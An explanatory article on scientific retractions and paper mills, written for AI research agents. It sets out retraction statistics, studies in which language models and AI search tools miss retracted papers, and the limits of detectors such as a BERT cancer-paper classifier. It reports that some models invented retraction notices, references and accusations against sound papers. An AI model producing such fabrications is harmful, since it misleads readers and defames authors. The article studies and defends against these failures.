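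Here i₀ is the incidence in the starting year t₀ and g is the yearly growth rate. Incidence doubles every ln 2 ÷ g years. This doubling time came to 5.6 years, so a paper's risk of retraction grew by about 13% a year.

The median delay between publication and retraction fell from about 21 years for papers published in 1992 to about 2 years for papers from the last decade. Part of that drop arises because recent papers have not been out long enough to be retracted after 21 years. For the same reason, the 0.12% retraction rate for 2021 papers will probably rise somewhat.

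The incidence of retraction varies widely by field, country and publisher. Computer science papers from 2021 had about 4.5 times the overall incidence, although databases cover conference proceedings unevenly, which may inflate the figure. Papers from China and India also had about 4.5 times the overall incidence, and papers from the United States about 0.2 times. China's incidence doubled every 3.5 years, while Germany's fell over the three decades. The incidence at Taylor & Francis and at Springer Science + Business Media doubled in less than five years, while at Nature Portfolio and Oxford University Press it was flat or falling. Two or three publishers accounted for half of all retractions of 2021 papers.

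An agent that used these rates to mark down every paper from China or India would mostly be marking down sound work. Even where the retraction rate is 4.5 times the average, journals have retracted only about 0.5% of papers. Venturini and colleagues also warn that English-language journals may scrutinize non-native authors more intensely.

Hindawi, an open-access publisher, had by far the most unusual retraction rate. Retraction Watch testified to a US congressional subcommittee in April 2026 that Wiley bought Hindawi and then retracted 11,000 papers, which caused the spike in retractions around 2023. That mass retraction is probably evidence of both large-scale fraud and a publisher finally cleaning up.

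The worldwide rise in retractions is ambiguous in the same way. In testimony, Retraction Watch called it "a sign of progress" but added that retractions still take too long and happen less often than they should. Venturini and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the rise reflects more misconduct or better detection, but they suspect that pressures across the whole research system play a part. The share of authors with a retracted paper doubled every 5.7 years, nearly the same pace as the share of papers retracted, and they argue that editors alone are unlikely to explain this. But when publishers retract more papers, more authors have a retraction, so better policing would also make the two rates similar.

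Better policing could explain much of the growth in retractions. In surveys, about 2% of scientists admit to serious misconduct. If the retraction rate kept doubling every 5.6 years from 0.12%, it would take about 23 years to reach 2%. The comparison is rough because one figure counts scientists and the other counts papers, but it suggests that journals could keep retracting more each year for decades with no change in how researchers behave. Some of the growth must still come from new kinds of abuse, since authors in 1992 had hardly any way to generate text by computer. Developers who train paper-mill detectors on retracted papers face the same ambiguity, because their examples come from publishers that chose to investigate.

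### What a clean record is worth

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 3% of papers are dubious. Suppose also that journals have retracted 0.12% of papers and, generously, that all of those are dubious. Out of a million papers, 30,000 are dubious, and journals have retracted 1,200 of them. If an agent looks up a paper and finds no retraction, the chance that the paper is dubious is

(30,000 − 1,200) ÷ (1,000,000 − 1,200) ≈ 2.9%

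The lookup lowered the chance from 3% to 2.9%. These figures are illustrative, since the 3% is a round number and the 0.12% comes from papers published in 2021, so they describe different sets of papers. The conclusion barely depends on the exact figures. Sokolov estimates that about two papers per 1,000 are now retracted each year, and using 0.2% gives 2.8%. The rate for computer science, about 0.54%, gives 2.5%, though a field with that many retractions probably has more dubious papers to begin with.

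In the previous section's terms, the retraction record is a test with a sensitivity of 4% and a specificity of nearly 100%, so finding a notice is much stronger evidence than finding none. If 90% of retracted papers are dubious and the rest are cases such as duplicates, a notice raises the chance that a paper is dubious from 3% to 90%, a likelihood ratio of about 290. The likelihood ratio for a clean record is about 0.96. An agent that cites "this study has not been retracted" in a paper's favor gives readers almost no information, and none if the paper was published last month.

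### How dubious papers reach guidelines and patents

While a dubious paper stays in good standing, other documents come to rely on it. The Pharmakon Neuroscience Network was an authorship-for-sale scheme that looked like a scientific collaboration, according to Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026). Papers listing it as an affiliation began to appear in 2019, often with coauthors in several countries, and the scheme became public in August 2022. *Beyond Retractions* (2026), a case study of the network, describes authors who cited one another and acknowledged a fake funder. Only some of their papers have been retracted.

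McIntosh (2026), in *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, followed nearly 2,000 of the network's publications. Patents cited 480 of them, policy documents cited 57, and clinical guidelines cited 12. Nearly a quarter of the publications were linked to at least one grant. McIntosh also traced 278 of the network's authors, of whom more than 90% kept publishing after the network was exposed and 23% were linked to a grant.

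The 12 papers cited in guidelines may matter more than the 480 cited in patents, because doctors act on guidelines, while patents cite earlier work for many reasons, including to show how an invention differs from it. The sale of an author slot does not prove that the data are false, so some of these papers may be sound.

When an agent finds a treatment recommended in a guideline, the guideline looks authoritative because it has a respected publisher and no retraction notice. But the recommendation may rest on a dubious paper that appears only in the guideline's reference list, and an agent that looks up only the sources it cites itself will never check that paper.

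### What models know without searching

In September 2024, Thelwall and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, without web search, so its answers relied on its training alone. They gave it the titles and abstracts of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had drawn other concerns. They chose the papers with the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, because the problems with these were most likely to have appeared in its training data. They asked it to grade each paper's quality 30 times, using the criteria of the UK's national research assessment. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores.

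The model had not been asked about retractions, and a few came too late for its training data. But a retraction matters a good deal when judging a paper's quality. In a follow-up test, the researchers took 61 claims from retracted papers, excluding papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, and asked the model ten times whether each claim was true. It agreed about two-thirds of the time.

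Thelwall later took the 161 papers from that set that journals had retracted before October 2023 and asked three models directly whether each had been retracted. The models were GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B, the same three that found "clear errors" in most of the articles they read. All were offline but had training data from after the retractions. In 82%, 84% and 88% of cases, they wrongly answered that the paper had not been retracted.

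Many of the models' explanations mentioned only that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, which suggests that the models often didn't consult their memory. All three recognized the same 14 retractions. If each had recognized retractions independently at its observed rate, the expected overlap would have been less than one. Even when the models recognized a retraction, they often got the details wrong. Gemma correctly identified a paper on near-ambient superconductivity as retracted but wrongly listed fabricated data among the reasons. According to the notice, the paper misreported where the materials came from, how the team had measured them and how it had processed the data.

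Thelwall also asked the models the same question about 34,070 articles from MDPI journals that had not been retracted. The models made only 55 false claims of retraction when given the full text, and 28 when given only the title and abstract. The full-text error rate of 0.11% excludes the nearly half of replies that contained no usable answer. Some of the false claims were elaborate, including an invented retraction notice with a journal, an identifier and accusations of plagiarism against a paper that had no such problem.

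Together, the two tests show that models can tell some retracted papers from sound ones but hardly ever say so. Given titles and abstracts, the three models said "retracted" for about 15% of the retracted papers and fewer than 0.06% of the sound ones. That gives a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about 2.1, an extreme lean toward answering no. A "retracted" answer is therefore informative, with a likelihood ratio of about 260. Journals have retracted about 0.12% of ordinary papers, so among these perhaps one "retracted" answer in four would be right, and fewer if the models know less about obscure retractions. Thelwall suggests that it seems safe to ignore such claims, but an agent that can search would do better to check each one with a single lookup.

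This comparison probably overstates the models' ability, because few of the sound articles resembled the famous retracted ones. Konradin Metze of the State University of Campinas in Brazil and colleagues ran a harder test, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with one of the longest retraction records in science, and 50 were papers by Boldt that had not been retracted. The rest were by other people named J. Boldt.

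On average the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly called almost 18% of Boldt's other papers retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes. They were therefore less than three times as likely to call a Boldt paper retracted when it had been as when it had not. The chatbots seem to have been reacting partly to the name. An agent can reasonably doubt Boldt's other papers, but it should not express that doubt by falsely saying that a journal has retracted them.

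Three months later, the researchers gave seven of the chatbots the same prompt and a shorter one. Some answers now described papers as "worth double-checking" or as likely to have been retracted. Metze considers such hedging useless in practice. It probably is for a person working through a reference list, but an agent can act on it by looking the paper up.

### Tools that can search

The evidence is mixed on whether search helps AI assistants notice retractions, even though retraction notices are usually public. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 a question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers, in the form "Which study concludes that ...?" ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on a retracted paper and pointed out the retraction in about 47 of them. Grok pointed it out in 32 of its 69 answers based on retracted papers.

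DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once, but it also failed to identify any of the 20 papers in good standing that the researchers asked about, and invented references for all 20. Its single use of a retracted paper is therefore not good evidence of caution. None of the three models called any of the 20 sound papers retracted, which is encouraging, but with so few papers the true rate of false retraction claims could still be above 10%.

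*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) compared nine free tools between June and September 2025. The tools were asked five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. The first two questions asked for an overview of the paper's topic and for relevant articles on it. The other three asked for a summary of the paper, whether it had been retracted, and why.

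| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers included in topic overviews with no warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The three tools at the bottom are the ones that companies market for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that some of them rely on databases that are rarely synchronized with retraction notices. The tools also gave inconsistent answers. When asked the same question twice, Consensus gave answers that the researchers scored differently in 19 of 75 cases.

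The scoring was strict in counting "heavily criticized" as wrong if the answer did not say "retracted", but lenient in giving full marks on the overview questions to a tool that failed to find the paper. The test also included no questions about whether a sound paper had been retracted, so a tool that always answered "yes, retracted" would have done well on the fourth question. The study therefore measures how often tools miss retractions, but not whether they can tell retracted papers from sound ones.

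In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Aaron Tay, who writes about academic search tools, examines why particular tools fail and describes two tests, each with one retracted paper from 2020. In retrieval augmented generation, a model writes its answer from documents that a search has found. The first paper, on mentorship in science, had drawn wide criticism before its retraction. Elicit, Ai2 Scholar QA and the deep research modes of general chatbots flagged the retraction, while scite's assistant, SciSpace, Undermind and Primo Research Assistant summarized the paper without mentioning it. Scopus AI left the paper out of its results.

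The second retraction had attracted one Retraction Watch post and one brief comment on PubPeer, a site where readers criticize papers. OpenAI's and Gemini's deep research modes caught it because they search the whole web and found the post. Ai2 Scholar QA, which had done well on the first, repeated the finding without a warning. Tay thinks the tool had relied on other papers' criticism of the first study, and no other paper had discussed the second. Undermind went from failing to passing because its record of the title contained the word "RETRACTED". Two papers are too few to rank the tools, but they show that success often depends on how much other people have written about a retraction.

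Tay also uploaded the second paper as a PDF. Google's NotebookLM, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the academic tools all summarized it without mentioning the retraction. Stamping "RETRACTED" across the page made no difference unless the user asked about the paper's status.

No published test seems to have covered the search-connected models of 2026. They are better at searching than the models of 2025, so they may well notice more retractions, particularly when asked about them directly. But they still need to look, and most of the failures Tay found came from tools that had the record or the PDF available and didn't check it.

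### Looking up a paper's status

Ordinary software can check for retractions, so the remedy doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Most journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that the software can look up in Crossref's copy of the Retraction Watch data. When the agent opens a paper, the software adds the paper's retraction status, the date of any notice and the journal's reason to the agent's notes as a fixed field. It looks up every cited DOI again before the final report goes out.

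A fixed field for retraction status matters because free text loses details as it passes from model to model. *Dead Science Walking* proposes scoring AI scientists on their awareness of retractions and notes that a system can't give retracted evidence less weight if the status never reaches it. Tay found that scite's assistant and Primo could retrieve a record correctly labeled as retracted and still summarize the paper with no warning. Tay therefore recommends using simple pattern-matching code to add the label next to the citation, and giving the model the retraction notice as context.

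Few papers change status during a ten-minute search, so the second lookup mainly catches papers that reached the report by another route, such as a reference the model remembered from training. For agents that store notes for months, it also catches status changes like those of the Frass trial.

Some tools hide retracted papers. Tay favors this as the default, with an option to show them clearly marked. Labenbacher and colleagues think hiding suits research tools, but that general chatbots should show the paper and state its status, because people have legitimate reasons to ask about retracted work. Hiding a paper also hides its retraction notice, while the model may still repeat the finding if it learned it in training. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, confidently repeats a claim that the scientific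 record no longer supports. For the family who has heard about the 435 days, an answer explaining that the journal retracted the trial is more useful than one that never mentions it.

A DOI lookup also misses some problems. Venturini and colleagues warn that retraction flags can be missing, late or wrong. When Thelwall and colleagues merged the Retraction Watch list with retractions from Scopus, a large index of journals, they found that one article can appear under two DOIs, because some journals publish the retraction as a separate document. Matching by title didn't solve this, since databases spell symbols such as β differently. A yes-or-no retraction flag can also leave out an expression of concern, which was the only warning on the Frass trial for two years.

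Preprints, which authors post before peer review, often have their own DOIs. A journal can retract the published version while the preprint's record shows no retraction, so the software has to find the published version and check that too. Repository copies and dataset pages, such as those for the Frass trial, have the same problem.

An uploaded PDF bypasses the search step, where most tools would check for retractions. Tay suggests that the software extract the DOI from the file, look it up and warn the user of any retraction, even if nothing in the PDF indicates one. The software would have to use the title to identify a scan or a draft with no DOI.

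The hardest case is a sound-looking paper that builds on a retracted one. The systematic review that repeated the Frass survival figures is a separate publication, so looking up its DOI won't show the trial's status. An agent can also check the review's reference list, and tools such as the Feet of Clay detector look for papers that cite many retracted works. But some papers cite a retracted work only in passing or because it was retracted, so a citation doesn't show that a paper's conclusions depend on it. A database lookup can't determine whether the review's conclusion would hold without the trial, so the agent has to work that out itself.

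### When a conclusion loses one of its supports

Language models may be bad at this step. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested ten open-weight models on it. "Retraction" here means withdrawing a premise in the middle of a conversation, not withdrawing a published paper. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. For example, A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority. The answer is still B, who has the highest score.

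All ten models answered the opening question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same. They tended to abandon the conclusion even when the remaining evidence was enough to support it. The gap was wider on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, at 81.3% versus 30.9%. It reversed on a test of tracking events in short stories, at 56.4% versus 64.5%.

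Letting the models write out brief reasoning first raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence improved results by only about three percentage points on average across the four tasks. Training them on such cases worked better, but the gains carried over only modestly to other kinds of problem.

These were mostly small models on artificial puzzles, and stronger models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a research agent could easily make the same error. An agent that had relied on one of the HER2 reviews and then learned of its expression of concern should keep the conclusion, which other publications supported, and replace the citation. One way to encourage this is to delete the retracted paper from the notes and have the model write a new synthesis from the remaining sources, without showing it the earlier answer. Park and colleagues did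 not test this. When they blocked the models' access to their earlier answers within the same conversation, accuracy on cases where the answer should have stayed the same barely changed on the candidate task and fell on two of the other three.

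## Detecting paper-mill papers

A retraction lookup finds only papers that journals have already retracted. To judge the rest, an agent needs evidence from the papers themselves. Paper mills leave such evidence because they produce papers in bulk and reuse text, images and data. Researchers have built detectors for most of these traces, and the most ambitious one flagged almost 10% of the cancer literature. How much a flag should count against a paper depends on how often the detector flags honest work, and its developers measured that only on unusually good papers.

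### How mills work

A typical mill manuscript starts as a template of premade sentences in which only the gene, drug or cancer type changes. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) describe the rest of the process in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. The mill makes up experiments or alters figures from earlier papers, then sells authorship to researchers who need publications, so the people named on a paper may never have met. One Russian mill had more than 800 customers at over 300 universities in at least 39 countries. Mills may send a manuscript to several journals at once, and they probably return to journals that accepted their earlier work. They often cite their own papers, possibly as part of what the customer buys.

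Messages between researchers and apparent mill contacts suggest that some mills also bribe editors and manipulate peer review. Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina (2026), in *AI for detecting paper mill papers*, mention reports of editors taking part. They also explain that honest editors miss many mill papers because the papers are scattered over many journals and reviewers usually examine them one at a time, while a template becomes visible only when several papers made from it are compared.

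Estimates of how many papers come from mills are rough. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes Adam Day, who runs the detection company Clear Skies. Day put the share at up to 2% of the papers published in 2022 and closer to 3% in biology and medicine, with cancer research possibly much worse. An analysis of 53,000 submissions to six publishers found that 2% to 46% were suspect, depending on the journal. Full Fact's *Paper Mills* compares mills to a virus that mutates in response to each new check, and mills have already adapted to most of the checks below.

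### Traces in the wording, reagents and images

Some mills copy published text and run it through paraphrasing software to get past plagiarism checks. The software also replaces technical terms, so "immune system" becomes "invulnerable framework" and "signal to noise" becomes "flag to clamor". Researchers call these tortured phrases. The Problematic Paper Screener, built by Cabanac and colleagues, searches the literature for known examples, and a person then checks each hit. Besançon (2025), in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, reports that the screener found 6,583 papers with tortured phrases published by the engineering society IEEE. The human check is necessary because a paper can quote tortured phrases as examples, as Besançon's essay does.

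Besançon points out that researchers who write awkward English still know the standard terms of their own field. So, unlike most clues based on language, a tortured phrase counts against an author without casting suspicion on non-native speakers in general. It shows that someone disguised copied text, which is a good reason to doubt the data as well. But a mill can avoid the screener by using a modern language model, which will reword a paragraph and leave standard terms like "immune system" unchanged. A few careless authors have left in chatbot phrases such as "regenerate response". More careful use is hard to spot, and honest authors use the same models to polish their English.

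Reagents are harder to disguise. Many mill papers describe amplifying or silencing a gene, which requires short strands of DNA or RNA that match the gene. Authors usually print the sequences, and anyone can compare them with public databases. If a sequence matches a different gene, or nothing, the experiment can't have worked as described. Readers can also check cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing for years. Some papers name lines that can't be confirmed in any repository or earlier record, and others use lines that turned out to come from a different tissue.

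Scancar and colleagues drew on three earlier studies that had found 873 cancer papers with such problems, 113 of them in two high-impact journals. Honest laboratories make these mistakes too, but that matters less for an agent than for a misconduct investigator, because a wrong sequence undermines the result whether or not anyone cheated. A mill can defeat the check by carefully copying correct sequences from a genuine paper.

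Mills also reuse images. The same picture of cells may appear in two papers as the result of different experiments, sometimes rotated or cropped to hide the reuse. Programs such as ImageTwin compare figures automatically, and volunteers post the matches on PubPeer. A match between unrelated papers is strong evidence of a mill, since two laboratories can't take the same photograph, although individual researchers also manipulate images on their own. The method fails if the mill makes a new image each time, which image generators have made easy.

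### Authors and editors

A mill can change its wording more easily than it can replace the people who buy and accept its papers. In a 2025 study in *PNAS*, Richardson and colleagues looked for fraud in the relationships among those people. According to *Confronting the inevitable*, Singer's 2025 letter responding to the study, Richardson's team looked for implausible ties between authors and editors. Editors at a large journal normally handle papers from a changing mix of strangers. If one editor keeps accepting papers from the same small group, and members of that group also edit one another's papers, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence.

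Other links between papers, such as the affiliation that the Pharmakon papers share, can expose a mill in the same way. Network methods can catch a paper whose text and figures look flawless. A mill can respond by selling all the author slots on a paper to colleagues at one hospital, or by spreading its papers over more editors. An agent reading one paper can seldom use these methods, because many journals don't name the handling editor. Odd connections are also better evidence of how a paper got published than of whether its data are real.

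### Numbers that cannot be right

Some fabricated results are arithmetically impossible. Brown and Heathers published the best-known check, the GRIM test, in 2017. Suppose a paper reports that 23 patients rated their pain in whole numbers from 0 to 10, and that the mean was 4.40. The 23 ratings must add up to a whole number, so the only possible means near 4.40 are:

101 ÷ 23 = 4.39

102 ÷ 23 = 4.43

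No set of 23 whole-number ratings has a mean of 4.40, so something in the report is wrong. The error may be innocent. If three patients skipped the question, the mean could be 88 ÷ 20 = 4.40, and only the reported number of patients would be wrong. The test works only for small groups, because with 100 or more patients the possible means are at most 0.01 apart, so every mean with two decimals is possible. A related program, statcheck, recalculates p-values from the other statistics in the same sentence.

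An agent can run these checks in seconds, but it also has to act on the results. A fabricator can pass them by inventing a full spreadsheet of patients and calculating the averages from it. Raw data offer less protection than they seem to. *Integrity and trust in anesthesiology research* cites a warning by Dubiner and Arbel-Groissman that people can easily fake the output of microscopes and other laboratory instruments, often by editing a spreadsheet. The same two researchers found duplicated and impossible values while reviewing papers, so not every fabricator makes the data plausible. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of statistical checks in psychology, notes that researchers rarely share their data and that the frauds it covers were discovered only because individuals noticed something odd and pursued it.

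Language models can now invent entire tables of results, and *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) tested whether software could recognize them. The researchers had GPT-4o write papers about language technology with made-up experiments, using the abstracts of real papers as a guide. After filtering, they had 976 fabricated papers and 1,012 recent human ones. Their detector uses a small language model to measure how predictable each table is, first with the numbers hidden and then with only the digits visible. In fabricated papers, the headings tended to be conventional while the digits were unusual for a table of that kind. The fabricated tables also had more repeated values and more columns that rose or fell steadily.

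Huang and colleagues set their detector's threshold to wrongly flag about 5% of human-written papers. At that threshold, it caught 93.3% of GPT-4o papers but only 21.8% of papers by GPT-5.2, which it had not seen in training. The likelihood ratio of a flag fell from about 17 to about 4. Mills can use newer models than GPT-5.2, so the current detection rate may be lower still. Human reviewers are not a good substitute, since three doctoral students who looked at 50 tables did only moderately better than guessing, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.66.

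### A classifier for cancer papers

Scancar and colleagues reasoned that if mills fill in premade sentences, the pattern should show in titles and abstracts, which anyone can read even when the article is behind a paywall. They took 2,202 retracted cancer papers labeled "paper mill" in the Retraction Watch database and added 2,202 controls that they presumed to be genuine. They used 70% of these papers to train BERT, an older and fairly small language model, to classify single sentences. A paper's score is the average over the sentences in its title and abstract, and the researchers chose a threshold that kept false positives low.

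They tested the model on 551 held-out papers. It caught 239 of the 276 mill papers, a sensitivity of 0.87, and left 263 of the 275 controls unflagged, a specificity of 0.96. They then tested it on 3,094 suspected mill papers from image sleuths' lists and 3,100 new controls. Sensitivity was again 0.87, and specificity was 0.99. The model also flagged 72% of the 873 papers with faulty sequences or cell lines, even though it had no information about the reagents. That is a good sign that it responds to more than style, because those papers had come under suspicion for unrelated reasons.

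Scancar and colleagues then ran their model on 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. The share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. The number flagged peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. They suggest that publishers have started to act against mills, that mills have moved to new templates with the help of AI, or that PubMed, the index they used, has not yet listed all the latest papers. The low early figures are also uncertain, since most of the training examples date from 2013 to 2023 and older mills may have written differently.

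Flag rates varied widely by country and subject. The model flagged 36% of papers whose first author worked in China, 20% of those from Iran, 16% from Saudi Arabia, 15% from Egypt, 13% each from Pakistan and Malaysia, and 2% from the United States. Rates were highest for stomach, bone and liver cancer, at 20% to 22%, and under 2% for epidemiology and for supportive care. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, the share of papers flagged passed 10% in 2022, so an agent can't avoid these papers by sticking to prestigious journals.

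### What a flag is worth at different base rates

Scancar and colleagues calculated that if 10% of cancer papers come from mills, about 70% of the papers the model flags are mill products. As with Agent A, this share depends heavily on the base rate, and it also depends on specificity. This table shows how the share varies, with sensitivity fixed at 0.87. The column for 0.90 specificity is hypothetical.

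| Share of papers from mills | Specificity 0.90 | Specificity 0.96 | Specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 71% | 91% |
| 3% | 21% | 40% | 73% |
| 0.12% | 1% | 3% | 9% |

The usual estimate is that 3% of biomedical papers come from paper mills. The retraction rate for papers from 2021 is 0.12%. That is far too low as an estimate of the share of mill papers, but it shows what happens in a field with few of them.

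The 9.87% also needs correcting, because it includes false alarms and leaves out the mill papers that the model missed. If p is the true share of mill papers, then:

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

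With a specificity of 0.96, the estimated share of the cancer literature that comes from mills (p) is 0.0587 ÷ 0.83, or about 7%. With 0.99, it is 0.0887 ÷ 0.86, or about 10%. With 0.90, it is slightly below zero, which means false alarms alone could account for every flag. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the specificity.

### Why the specificity is doubtful

Scancar and colleagues chose control papers that were very likely to be genuine, because a random sample would have included some undetected mill papers. A third came from Norway, Sweden and Finland, which had no mill retractions on record. Another third came from four elite journals, *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*. Most of the rest were highly cited papers from Taiwan, and the last 5%, or 101 papers, were by Chinese teams in the same four journals.

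That mixture contains nothing like an ordinary honest paper from a busy provincial hospital, such as a small study of one gene in stomach cancer, written in stock phrases because its authors learned to write from other papers. The model could separate the two groups partly by ambition, topic or national writing habits. A specificity of 0.96 or 0.99 measures only how rarely it flags elite, Nordic and Taiwanese work. Diagnostic tests have the same problem. They look more accurate when developers compare severely ill patients with healthy volunteers than when doctors use them on people who might have a different illness.

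The higher figure is probably less trustworthy. The 3,100 controls in the second test came from the Nordic countries and the elite journals, without the Taiwanese group. False alarms fell from 12 in 275 (4.4%) to 27 in 3,100 (0.9%), possibly because the Taiwanese papers had caused many of the false alarms in the first test.

The share of papers flagged limits how low the model's specificity can be. If the model flags only 2% of American cancer papers, it can't be wrongly flagging many more than 2% of the honest ones, so its specificity there is at least about 98%. Specificity matters most for Chinese papers, which account for 68% of all flags. The model flagged 3.9% of papers from the rest of the world, and a specificity of 96% could explain that rate even if none of them came from a paper mill.

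For China, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a mill share of 38% if the specificity is 0.96, 24% if it is 0.80 and 10% if it is 0.70. At 0.96, the model has wrongly flagged about 12,000 Chinese papers, and at 0.80, about 76,000. No published test shows which specificity is closest to the truth. If the first test had the same mix of controls as the whole set, it included only about 14 papers from China, all from elite journals.

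### The dispute over Chinese papers

In letters that the *BMJ* published online in April and May 2026, critics objected that the paper-mill examples came largely from China, that the controls were a poor comparison, and that the model might penalize the English of non-native speakers.

Scancar and colleagues had already addressed this charge in their paper. They argued that a model biased against Chinese authors should produce too many false alarms on Chinese papers, but theirs produced few false alarms of any kind. Most of its mistakes were mill papers it missed, and 90% of those had a first author in China, compared with 47% of the papers in the two tests. On this reading, the model is, if anything, too lenient toward Chinese papers.

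The comparison with 47% is misleading because half of the test papers were controls, few of which came from China. The two tests contained 6,745 papers, so 47% is about 3,170. If nearly all of these were mill papers, Chinese authors wrote roughly 90% of the 3,370 mill papers. They also wrote 90% of the mill papers that the model missed, as one would expect if it missed Chinese and other mill papers at the same rate, so this share is no evidence of leniency toward Chinese papers.

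The 90% also concerns dishonest papers that the model misses, while the critics worry about honest Chinese papers that it flags. A model can easily make both mistakes. The small number of false alarms would be a better defense if the controls had included ordinary Chinese papers. The Taiwanese papers help, since many of their authors presumably write English with similar habits, but these were the most cited papers from Taiwan. Scancar and colleagues accept that some risk of bias remains and recommend that future work verify a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers by hand. A few hundred would be enough to tell a specificity of 0.96 from one of 0.80.

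The letters give good reason to distrust the size of the 36% figure, but none of this shows that the figure is mostly false. The letters give weaker reason to doubt that Chinese cancer research has a serious paper-mill problem, because retraction records and studies of faulty reagents also point to China, where hospitals have often required doctors to publish.

### When the controls come from the same journals

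Markowitz (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Retractions Revisited*, pairing each of 800 biomedical papers that journals had retracted for fraud with an unretracted paper from the same journal and year, nearly always on the same topic. A model that counted words in 109 categories, such as causal terms and adjectives, was 71.6% accurate, with a sensitivity of 75.1% and a specificity of 68.0%. A version that used all common words and word pairs was 75.6% accurate. Guessing would have been 50% accurate, since half of the papers were fraudulent.

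Several differences besides the controls could explain the gap between 68% and 96%. Markowitz's methods were simpler than BERT, although a model that represents each paper with a neural network trained on scientific text did no better than the word counts. The papers covered all kinds of fraud in many fields, and a lone researcher who falsifies one figure doesn't use a template that a model could detect. Some of the controls may also be mill papers, since they come from journals that have published fraud, and correctly flagging them would count as a false alarm. Even so, the result suggests that a specificity of 0.96 on ordinary papers is optimistic.

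A flag from Markowitz's word-category model has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If 3% of papers are fraudulent, a flagged paper has about a 7% chance of being fraudulent. Markowitz concludes that the model is not accurate enough to detect future fraud.

Fraudulent papers used fewer adjectives than honest ones, by about half a standard deviation. Markowitz interprets this as a lack of detail, since people describing an experiment that never happened have less to describe. The fraudulent papers were also easier to read, unlike in his 2016 study with Hancock, and Markowitz suspects that mills now write in a simple, formulaic way. An agent that judges papers by their prose could therefore be misled, because clear writing was, if anything, a mild sign of fraud. The odds that a fraudulent paper shared its data were about 0.37 times those of an honest paper.

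### Citations from other flagged papers

Some of the same researchers later used the classifier to study citations. Xu's (许, 2026) Chinese news report, *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*, describes their analysis of 33,159 papers from 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals. The classifier flagged 4,085 papers (12.3%), including at least one in every journal except *Nature Cancer*. Flagged papers received up to twice as many citations as the rest, many of them from other flagged papers. In two journals, flagged papers supplied 57% of all citations. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) adds that the flagged papers had few readers relative to their citations.

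Day objected that earlier work had found false positives in the classifier's results. Adrian Barnett, a statistician on both studies, replied that some of the 4,085 papers are probably genuine but that in such a large sample this wouldn't change the overall pattern. That holds if the false positives are random, but a large sample doesn't correct a systematic error. Such an error could arise because honest researchers who work on the same fashionable genes also cite one another. The gap between citations and readers is harder to explain innocently, since real interest in a paper should bring readers too.

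For agents, the citation pattern may matter more than the exact number of fake papers. Search tools often rank papers partly by citations, so a mill that sells citations also raises its papers' ranking. If an agent finds ten flagged papers that report the same effect of the same gene and cite one another, it should not count them as ten independent confirmations.

### What an agent may infer from one flag

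An agent can't run the classifier, because Scancar and colleagues keep the model and code private so that mills can't test manuscripts against them. Three journals from a large publisher use it to screen submissions. Editors there never reject a manuscript because of a flag alone, and a person always makes the final decision. An agent should treat a flag from this or any other model with the same caution.

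Suppose the flagged paper is about a gene in liver cancer and the agent starts from a 3% chance that a mill wrote it. In the table above, the chance after the flag is 40%, or anywhere from 21% to 73% if the specificity is unknown. That range is too wide for the agent to state a single figure with confidence, but it justifies more checking because even 21% is seven times the starting chance. The agent can look for comments on PubPeer, compare the sequences with a gene database, and test whether the reported means are possible.

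Each result then changes the odds again. If a failed sequence check is ten times as common among mill papers as among honest ones, it would raise a 40% chance that a paper came from a mill to about 87%. This assumes the two clues are independent, but they probably overlap, since the classifier flagged most of the papers with faulty reagents. The true figure would then be lower, although the wrong sequence would still undermine the experiment on its own.

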